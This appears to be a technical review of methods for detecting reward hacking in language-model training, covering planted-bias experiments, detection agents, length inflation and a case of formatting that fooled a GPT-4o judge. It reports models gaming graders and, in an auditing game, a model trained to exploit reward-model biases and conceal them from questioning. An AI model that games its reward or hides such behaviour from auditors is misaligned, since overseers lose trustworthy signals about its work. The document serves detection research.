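On an ordinary run nobody knows the right answer, so it's hard to tell whether this procedure finds it. In CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), a setup from Wang, Hao and colleagues, the experimenter knows the bias because a second judge adds a bonus for a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B with one planted feature per run: specific words, blessing phrases (which they call tone), self-praise, or a rigid three-part format. Each feature was tested on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. The model hacked the reward in six of the eight runs, all except tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench.

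Their definition of onset uses two measurements at each training step t:

G(t) = average of (score with the bonus − score without it)

M(t) = percentage of top-scoring answers that contain the feature

An answer counts as top-scoring if it scores at least 0.99 with the bonus. The onset is the first step where G and M, each smoothed over five steps, both reach their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, Wang, Hao and colleagues tried 12 combinations, with G at 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and M at 15, 20, 25 or 30%. They report the most common result as the onset, and the earliest and latest results as its range.

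The two scores differ only by the bonus of 0.5, so a G of 0.08 means that 16% of all answers earn it. Both measurements therefore track how widespread the feature is, and neither requires quality to stall. The onset is the point where the feature takes hold. The score without the bonus shows whether quality suffered, and that score levelled off or fell with the planted words and with self-praise.

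| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |

Most of the ranges are narrow. The exception is the format run, whose range is so wide that putting the onset at step 301 is barely more accurate than putting it at step 400. To check that people can see the features too, five of the authors labelled 120 answers from before, around and after the onset, without knowing which period each answer came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and only one of the other 35 received both "absent" and "dominant" labels.

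In some runs the damage was easy to miss because the hacked model still scored slightly higher than it had before training. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It scored 44.4 with the planted words and 43.2 with the tone bonus. Only self-praise left it below its starting score, at 36.1.

Checkpoints also need to be fairly close together to catch the rise. On HealthBench, the planted words rose from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps. The format on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

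### Why some features appear early

Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the order of the onsets with an odds ratio, which measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers before the hacking starts:

OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))]

B means the answer has the feature, and T means it succeeds at the task, here by scoring above 0.5 without the bonus. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of failed ones contain some phrase, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in failed answers. The ratio was calculated over the first 60 steps, before any of the onsets.

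In both datasets, the features with higher ratios appeared sooner. On VerInstruct, the planted words (1.09) appeared at step 116, the format (0.86) at step 301 and self-praise (0.53) at step 478. The proposed explanation is that when a feature often appears in good answers, rewarding quality also makes the feature more common, which gives the bonus more examples to act on. A feature that mostly appears in bad answers gains from the bonus but loses some of that gain on the quality part of the score.

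That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Six runs give two sets of three points, and self-praise comes last in both. Wang, Hao and colleagues also repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and concluded that the pattern held. A comparison between those two runs suggests otherwise:

| Bonus | Words on HealthBench: ratio, onset | Format on VerInstruct: ratio, onset | Higher ratio sooner? |
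|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79, step 133 | 0.88, step 316 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.91, step 91 | 0.86, step 301 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.87, step 70 | 0.95, step 262 | No |

With ratios from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, the order is wrong at all three bonus sizes. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two datasets have different prompts and standards of success, but it is the only one possible with the repeats. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that rarity is why two of the runs didn't hack. Rarity could also explain the order.

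The odds ratio is still a rough guide to where to look first. Features that accompany good answers, as length and headings often do, are the most likely to appear early. They are also the easiest to excuse, because they did indicate quality at the start of the run.

### Letting an agent read the logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a detection agent, a language model that searches a training log for the onset by itself. It is given the step, prompt, answer, rubric and overall score, but not how that score divides into quality and bonus. It can open any checkpoint, count phrases, run its own Python code and record its hypotheses. The researchers compared the agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and with two simple monitors. The monitors read three answers, along with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

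| Detector | Runs detected | Total error, in steps | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 6 of 6 | 120 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 269 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 | $1.56 |
| Simple monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 on those three | under $0.01 |
| Simple monitor that also sees scores | 3 of 6 | 300 on those three | under $0.01 |

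The agent's total error was 102 steps on the three runs that the simple monitors caught. The monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. In one of them, the planted words were a friendly closing line like "feel free to ask", which looks suspicious in a medical answer only once you notice that nearly every late answer has it and the early ones don't. Seeing the scores didn't help. However, the agent used about 17 times as many tokens as the monitors, so some of its advantage may come from reading more.

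Comparing only the start and end of a run isn't enough either. In an exploratory trial, an agent using a different model looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct words run. It correctly concluded that the trained model was gaming the judge, but put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

The agent was better at finding the step where a feature changed than at naming the feature. In the closing-line run, it placed the onset at step 86, only five steps early, but labelled the change length inflation even though it cited the "feel free" pattern as evidence. A second version of the agent, running on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench within one step but called it a format template. Someone using such a tool should trust the step more than the label, and read the answers around that step.

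The agent's false-alarm rate is also unclear, because the comparison covered only the six runs with reward hacking. All six used the same 4-billion-parameter policy and had a single planted feature with a large bonus. In a real run, length, headings and stock phrases may increase together, each with a smaller effect on the score, and nobody has tested the agent on that combination.

### When nobody knows what to look for

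A checklist of features can only be used to find the features on it, so an empty result is hard to interpret. In one subset of the data that *UNMASK* searched, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The preferences may have had no surface pattern, or they may have had one that the search couldn't represent.

A sparse autoencoder can provide a much longer list. It splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used one with about 61,000 labelled features. A "reader" model processes both sets of texts, and the method ranks the features by the difference in how many texts activate them. The reader needn't be the model under investigation, so saved answers are enough. The method found larger differences than asking a language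 model to compare the texts, which cost 2 to 8 times as much. In one post-training dataset, it helped uncover a quirk that no standard checklist would include. A model had learned to add "I hope it is correct" from maths prompts with a particular layout.

Asking a language model to summarise how the outputs changed is easier, but its summaries can be convincing and false. Yan and colleagues tested for this on their Diplomacy run by showing a judge one excerpt from early in training and one from late, and asking which came later. The judge answered with and without a hypothesis about what had changed. A good hypothesis should make the judge more accurate.

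| Source of the hypotheses | Helpfulness rating from experts (0 to 1) | Hypotheses that improved the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 |
| Single autoencoder features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 |
| Groups of related autoencoder features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 |

The experts, who had built the training environment, gave their highest ratings to the summaries, which did worst in the test. The test put the summaries at somewhat of a disadvantage, because excerpts of 250 tokens are too short to show a strategy that unfolds over a whole game, and for one of the two excerpts the researchers chose passages where the feature was present. The hypotheses also helped people less than they helped the judges. People's accuracy improved with 7 of 12 feature groups and 1 of 6 summaries. The early-or-late test is easy to run, and any hypothesis about a training run should pass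 it before anyone acts on it.

You can also search the grader for biases instead of searching the outputs. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose biases in a reward model and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing and answers with made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started from only 50 scored pairs of answers and identified six candidate biases, including polished language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Such a search adds candidates to the checklist, but the policy may not have exploited them.

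### An exercise with 52 invented biases

The hardest published test of finding an unknown feature is a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model on made-up documents describing 52 biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams had to work out what was wrong with the model. Its habits included putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, recommending films, and writing numbers with unnecessary decimals.

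Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the exercise with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Their model also exploited biases that it knew only from the documents and hadn't been trained to exploit. Questioning it worked until the team trained it to resist, and then its confession rate fell to nearly zero. Its internal activity revealed more. One autoencoder feature became active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, which suggests that these unrelated habits shared a mechanism. But the feature also responds to ordinary technical text, and the team didn't test whether it would have led an auditor to the answer.

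Automated investigators have had partial success. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the original game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%, but Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may overstate its ability. *AuditBench* (2026), which uses a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, found that tools that performed well on their own often failed to improve an investigating agent's results.

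Diagnosing an ordinary training run should be easier than this, because the person doing it has the early checkpoints and the scores, and the policy probably isn't hiding anything. The forum post *When are concealment features learned* examined the rebuilt model at each stage and found that internal features linked to deflecting questions appeared only after the model was trained to resist questioning, not when it learned to exploit the biases.

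Ordinary runs can also produce habits that, like many of the invented biases, appear only on certain prompts. A habit that affects every recipe hardly changes the average if 2% of the prompts are about cooking. In OpenAI's case, the 2.5% of responses that used the Nerdy personality accounted for 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The early-late comparison is therefore worth repeating within each type of prompt, even when the overall averages have barely moved.

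## Detecting length inflation

Length is the easiest feature to measure, but the average doesn't show whether the added words are useful. If answers to the ibuprofen question grow from 40 words to 120, the extra 80 words might name a safer painkiller and describe the signs of internal bleeding, or they might repeat the same warning three times. The reason graders reward length affects which tests are worth running.

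### How graders learn to favour length

Length inflation starts with human preferences. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) used a public set of human comparisons in which the preferred answer was longer in 58% of pairs. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) re-examined human and GPT-4 verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and found that answer length correlated strongly with win rate for both. Some of this preference is justified, since longer answers often contain more, but a reward model is trained only on which answer won, without the reasons for the choice.

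In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly reward models learn to prefer longer answers. They trained reward models on three datasets: human ratings of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-made comparisons of chat replies (RLCD). The correlations between score and length were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, although longer answers won only slightly more often in the data. They then rebalanced WebGPT so that longer answers no longer had an advantage. The correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the original model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, however, rebalancing left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.62, so the length imbalance in the data can't be the whole cause.

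*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in 4,000 outputs and described length as a confounder. The labels reflect both annotators' preference for length and their judgement of quality, so a reward model trained on those labels cannot separate the two.

LLM judges can have the same weakness. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a test with 23 answers that each contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers inserted the rephrased list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the doubled version. As a judge, GPT-4 failed much less often than the others. All the judges correctly declared a tie between two identical answers, so they recognised an exact copy more reliably than a paraphrase.

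### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also tried removing the reward model altogether. They rewarded answers only for being close to a target length:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is the target, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5. A simulated panel of LLM annotators then compared each trained model with the model it started from:

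| Dataset | Win rate with a learned reward model | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

A preference for long answers doesn't by itself explain the panel's choices. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-only training did, 141 tokens on average against 118, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the training did better because it penalized drifting from the starting model, which discouraged simple repetition and led the policy to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%, even though the answers were much longer. The experiment reflects badly on those reward models, which did no better than a word count, but it doesn't show that length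 is worthless.

### Rubrics that pay for additions

These were small models from 2023. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics create length inflation in another way, even though they ask for specific things. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into two classes. Presence-based criteria, which give credit for something the answer contains, such as at least three symptoms of a disease, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which give credit for something the answer avoids, such as a false statement or invented eligibility rules, carried 8.6%.

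The imbalance is understandable. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should include, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the share of criteria that the model met before and after training against the strong grader on medical prompts:

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
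| Specific claims | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Things to leave out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

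Presence-based satisfaction rose by 14.9 percentage points, while absence-based satisfaction fell by 2.0. Disclaimers, which take no medical knowledge to write, gained the most, and specific claims, which require such knowledge, gained much less. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. For a given prompt, longer answers tended to meet more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had no relationship with absence-based criteria.

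Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the same three frontier judges to compare the trained and untrained models. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and overall quality by 1.02. Conciseness changed the most, falling by 2.91 points, from 5.71 to 2.80. On that scale, 7 means that every sentence is necessary, 4 means some unnecessary content, and 1 means extreme padding.

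The instructions for the rubric-free comparison may have exaggerated the result, because under them a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it is close to the experiment's conclusion, and a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller margin. The same model's answers to HealthBench questions grew less, to 1.7 times their original length, and the judges disagreed less there too. Among pairs where both methods picked a winner, the judges with the rubric preferred the trained model in 68%, and those without it preferred the untrained model in 57%.

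All of this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out. Training a second model on a rubric with more weight on errors and padding would directly test whether presence-based criteria cause the growth. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* calls the behaviour "verbosity exploitation", meaning long answers with little substance that earn credit for completeness.

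### Newer graders may penalise length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading reward models now lean against long answers, whereas the 2023 results suggested that reward models favour them. The test used school maths problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more correct. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and an expanded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model passes if it scores the correct answer above the incorrect one. If length doesn't affect its scores, it should pass equally often with the short and long versions of the correct answer.

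| Reward model | Passes with short correct answer | Passes with long correct answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, so its 83.7% comes from length alone. The developers of the other four models had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Part of the drop may be justified, because expanding an answer to nearly three times its length can introduce mistakes or muddle the explanation. But a reward model has a serious problem if length makes it prefer a wrong answer to a right one, whether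 it favors long answers or short ones.

LLM judges also differ in their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses filler pairs, in which the longer answer adds only filler, and truncated pairs, in which the shorter answer has lost real content. On the filler pairs, two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred the longer answer, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. On the truncated pairs, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Using only the truncated pairs would make all the judges look equally biased towards length, when they were just penalising missing content.

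It's therefore worth testing the training grader before concluding that it rewards length. If it penalises filler and the answers are still growing, it probably isn't rewarding length itself. The growth may be a side effect of something else that takes up space, such as disclaimers, extra list items, or the headers and bullets that often come with longer answers.

### Five tests for padding

The first step is to compare score with length among answers to the same prompt, as in the search for suspects described earlier, because pooling prompts can give completely different results. On RewardBench 2, a general test set, the four newer reward models' scores had correlations with length between 0.27 and 0.47. Across 64 answers to the same maths question, their average correlations were between −0.02 and +0.03. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but the pooled figures alone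 would have suggested a strong preference for length in models that penalise it in a direct test.

With scores from before and after training, you can also estimate how much of the gain came from length. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. The average rise, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the gain at roughly constant length. On WebGPT this was only 0.02 of a total gain of 0.82, or about 2%. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The method needs old and new answers of similar length, and WebGPT had few because the average length had risen from 100 tokens to 230. In a more restrained training run, with more overlap in length, the share was 15%.

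If you have pairs with a known better answer, there is an even simpler measure. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as

LB = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

One of Zhao and colleagues' ordinary reward models, built on Gemma2-9B, was right 80.9% of the time when the better answer was longer and 47.6% of the time when it was shorter, a bias of 33 points. Although its overall accuracy was 66%, it did worse than chance when the shorter answer was better. A model that always picked the longer answer would have a bias of 100 points and an overall accuracy of 58%.

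Next, count the claims. Split each answer into separate factual statements, and have a reference judge or an expert mark each one correct or incorrect. Leave out statements that have no bearing on the question, and count a repeated claim only once. Dividing by the number of words gives a density. Here are some invented figures for a single prompt:

| Answer | Words | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Correct per 100 words | Incorrect per 100 words |
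|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 200 | 12 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Late, thorough | 500 | 29 | 2 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Late, padded | 500 | 15 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The difference is even clearer in the 300 added words, which gave the thorough answer 17 more correct claims and 1 more error, and the padded answer 3 more correct claims and 4 more errors. A small drop in density is normal, because the most important facts tend to come first and explanations take room.

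Totals matter as well as densities. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted claims from answers to 200 prompts at 8 checkpoints. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria made more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims stayed about the same (−0.01). Readers of the longer answers therefore see more false statements, even if each statement is as reliable as before. Pooling all the prompts hid this pattern, because hard prompts had both lower rubric scores and more errors.

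Repetition takes less work to measure. A program can calculate the share of an answer's five-word sequences that repeat earlier ones. This catches a model that is looping or copying itself, but it misses paraphrases like the doubled lists from 2023. Comparing the number of claims before and after removing duplicates catches those. If an answer makes 20 claims and only 11 are different, almost half are repeats, even if the wording varies.

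The next step is to check how many answers hit the token limit, the maximum length the training setup allows. Average length can level off because the policy has stopped padding or because its answers have reached the limit. On Stack, answers were already close to the limit before training, so they couldn't grow much, and Singhal and colleagues think this is one reason length explained less of the gain there. Mahmoud and colleagues set a limit of 2,000 tokens. At roughly four characters per token, their final average of 5,778 characters comes to about 1,400 tokens, so some answers were probably reaching the limit. If the share of cut-off answers is climbing, the average understates how long the answers would be without the limit, and some of the drop in quality may come from answers losing their conclusions.

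The last test is to shorten the answers and score them again. A model compresses each answer while keeping every distinct claim. After checking that the claims survived, the evaluator gives the short version to both the training grader and the reference judge. For example, a 400-word answer might score 0.80 with the training grader and 0.60 with the reference judge, while its 180-word version scores 0.62 and 0.61. In that case, the training grader was giving about 0.18 for words that didn't raise the reference judge's score. If both scores fall, the compression probably removed something useful. Rewriting also changes an answer's style, so a drop in the training score is strong evidence of a length bias only if other edits to the same answers don't produce a similar drop.

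### Win rates at equal length

Developers often compare a trained model with a baseline by asking a judge which answer is better for each of several hundred prompts. The resulting win rate mixes quality with length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, try to estimate what it would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

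P(win) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. This term uses tanh, which flattens out for large differences, because the hundredth extra sentence matters less than the first. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction and ψ is how much the model's chances depend on it. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all the instructions when d is set to zero.

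A model with θ = −0.4 and φ = 1 can seem to beat the baseline even though it would lose at equal length. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. Ignoring the difficulty term, the predicted win rate is then logistic(0.36), or 59%. With the length term set to zero, it falls to logistic(−0.4), or 40%. Doubling the difference in length would raise the uncorrected win rate only to 64%.

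In practice the correction removed much of the effect, though not all of it. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be either concise or as detailed as possible:

| Model | Raw win rate, from concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, from concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

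Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by going from concise to detailed answers. Either the correction left some length bias or the detailed answers were better, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) similarly reports that changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. A difference of a few points between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of improvement when their answers differ greatly in length.

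Correcting for length brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to the ranking by human voters on Arena, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also like long answers, so the closer match suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favored length more than they do.

A model could also game the correction by shortening its answers on prompts it handles badly. The regression would then attribute the low scores to length, and the corrected win rate would be too high. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression first attributes poor results to the model.

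The same formula works for comparing a late checkpoint with the starting model, but if nearly every answer from the checkpoint is longer than the starting model's answer to the same prompt, there are hardly any pairs of equal length to learn from. The corrected win rate is then an extrapolation that depends on the assumed shape of the length effect.

### Why a straight-line correction can misfire

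The relationship between length and reward score is often nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The score rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened out, and in some cases fell slightly.

Suppose the bias adds 1 point over the first 100 tokens and nothing afterwards. A developer who measures it on short answers and subtracts 0.01 points per token will take 4 points from a 400-token answer that gained only 1. Fitting a line to the whole range doesn't solve this. If answers are spread evenly between 0 and 400 tokens, the best-fitting line removes only 0.16 of the point gained over the first 100 tokens, then takes another 0.47 from a 400-token answer for the next 300 tokens, which added no bias. The corrected score then favours medium-length answers, whatever the question.

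A correction can also fit the overall curve well and still make a reward model worse at comparing answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which estimates the length effect across all prompts together. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average pooled correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But on maths problems, where each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to the same question, it lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%. The correction hurt AllenAI-Llama-8B most. It introduced a length bias, raising the correlation within a question from 0.03 to 0.15, and accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

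### When length is earned

Some answers should be long, either because relevant detail improves them, as in a recipe or a summary of a legal dispute, or because the user asked for detail. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which two common methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. A length-controlled win rate has the same problem, because it removes credit for everything that comes with length, including useful content.

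Evaluators can tell thorough answers from padded ones by checking which prompts now get longer answers. Before looking at any answers, they can sort the evaluation prompts into those that need a sentence or two and those that need a full explanation. If a model has become more thorough, its answers should grow mainly in the second group. If its answer to a yes-or-no question has also tripled in length, the extra text is probably padding.

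Another way to detect length inflation is to state the length in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many questions leave the expected length of an answer unclear, and that an explicit limit removes the ambiguity. An evaluator can give the starting model and the trained model the same limit, close to the starting model's usual length, and have the reference judge compare their answers. If the trained model has learned more about the subject, or which facts matter most, it should still win. If it only learned to write more, its advantage should mostly disappear. The comparison is unreliable if either model ignores the limit, so the evaluator needs to check the word counts first.

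If it is still unclear whether an answer is padded, a reader can cross out one sentence at a time and ask whether the person with the question would miss it. That person would miss the signs of internal bleeding if they were cut from a thorough answer to the ibuprofen question, but not the third reminder to consult a doctor in a padded one.

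## Detecting structural mimicry

Structural mimicry gives a wrong answer the format of a correct one. For example, a reply to the ibuprofen question might have a heading, three bullet points and a conclusion in bold, but wrongly tell the patient that the two drugs are safe together.

The surface features that earn credit depend on the grader. LLM judges and reward models may give higher scores to answers with headings and bold type. A similarity metric gives higher scores to wording close to a reference answer. Grading against an answer key checks only the final result, so a model trained this way can learn to write working that only resembles a derivation.

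### One run out of sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an unusually well-documented case, which Jinyan Su found by accident during a project on teaching models to decline unanswerable questions. Su trained four small models, each with four different mixtures of rewards. In one mixture, the only reward came from GPT-4o, which compared answers to HotpotQA questions with reference answers. An answer earned 1 if GPT-4o marked it correct and 0 otherwise. Su tracked progress on 150 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions not used in training, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

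Fifteen of the 16 runs looked normal. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, accuracy on SimpleQA stayed at about 5% for 400 steps and then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. The jump alone was suspicious, because SimpleQA tests whether a model knows particular facts, and training on other questions could hardly have taught it those facts.

Su then checked by program whether each answer contained the reference answer, or at least its significant words. On a fixed sample from the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference. (Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak of 95%.) Converted into counts, the percentages look like this:

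| 150 SimpleQA answers | Before training | After training on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, reference present | 7 | 7 |
| Judge passes, reference absent | 1 | 40 |
| Judge fails, reference present | 5 | 3 |
| Judge fails, reference absent | 137 | 100 |

GPT-4o credited seven answers containing the reference before training and seven afterwards. The whole improvement came from answers without the reference, which made up 40 of the 47 passes after training (85%).

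Random grading errors could have produced this result, so Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times. The pass rate stayed between 32% and 34%, and 95–97% of the answers got the same grade every time, so the result reflects bias rather than random error.

On HotpotQA, 59% of the answers contained headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The answers were also much longer and used more bold type and bullet points.

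To test whether the formatting earned the credit, Su asked GPT-4o to add headers, bullets and structure to answers from several runs without changing the underlying answer, then had GPT-4o grade them again. GPT-5 later did the same rewriting job. These are the percentages that GPT-4o marked correct:

| Model | Test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
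| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

The models that hadn't gamed the judge gained about 7 to 13 points from GPT-4o's formatting and 12 to 17 from GPT-5's. Su concludes that GPT-4o, the judge, rewards structure, and that the model that had gamed it had nothing left to gain because its style already suited the judge. This explanation fits three of that model's four results, but not its 10-point gain on SimpleQA.

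### Other explanations for the jump

String matching misses correct answers that are worded differently, so some of the 40 may be right. But the same check found the reference in seven of the eight answers that GPT-4o had passed before training. Paraphrase could explain the later figures only if the model had started rewording nearly every correct answer. Its answers had also grown longer, which makes an accidental match more likely. The check also rules out the possibility that the model was listing several candidate answers to get one past the judge, because the reference would then have appeared in the list.

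The reformatting test is easier to doubt because GPT-4o may know answers that a 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, and it could have corrected mistakes while adding the headers. GPT-5's rewrites produced larger gains, but either added facts or better formatting could explain that. Su doesn't report repeating the string match on the rewritten answers, which would help separate the two explanations. If the share containing the reference had risen from 8% to, say, 20%, the extra credit would have been for content.

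GPT-4o also doesn't seem to favor formatting in general. *Judging the Judges* gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, with headers, bold type and bullets. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, and GPT-4o chose it 53%.

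Both results can be right because GPT-4o compared two answers in one study and checked a single answer against a reference in the other. Length may also have contributed to the false credit in Su's run. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used GPT-4o and the same grading instructions as a training reward, warns that weaker judges may pass very long wrong answers. None of Su's tests separates length from headers, so the evidence that GPT-4o gave false credit is much stronger than the evidence about which feature caused it.

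This result also comes from a single run, which Su didn't repeat with a new random seed. Three other models trained on the same questions with the same judge never learned the trick.

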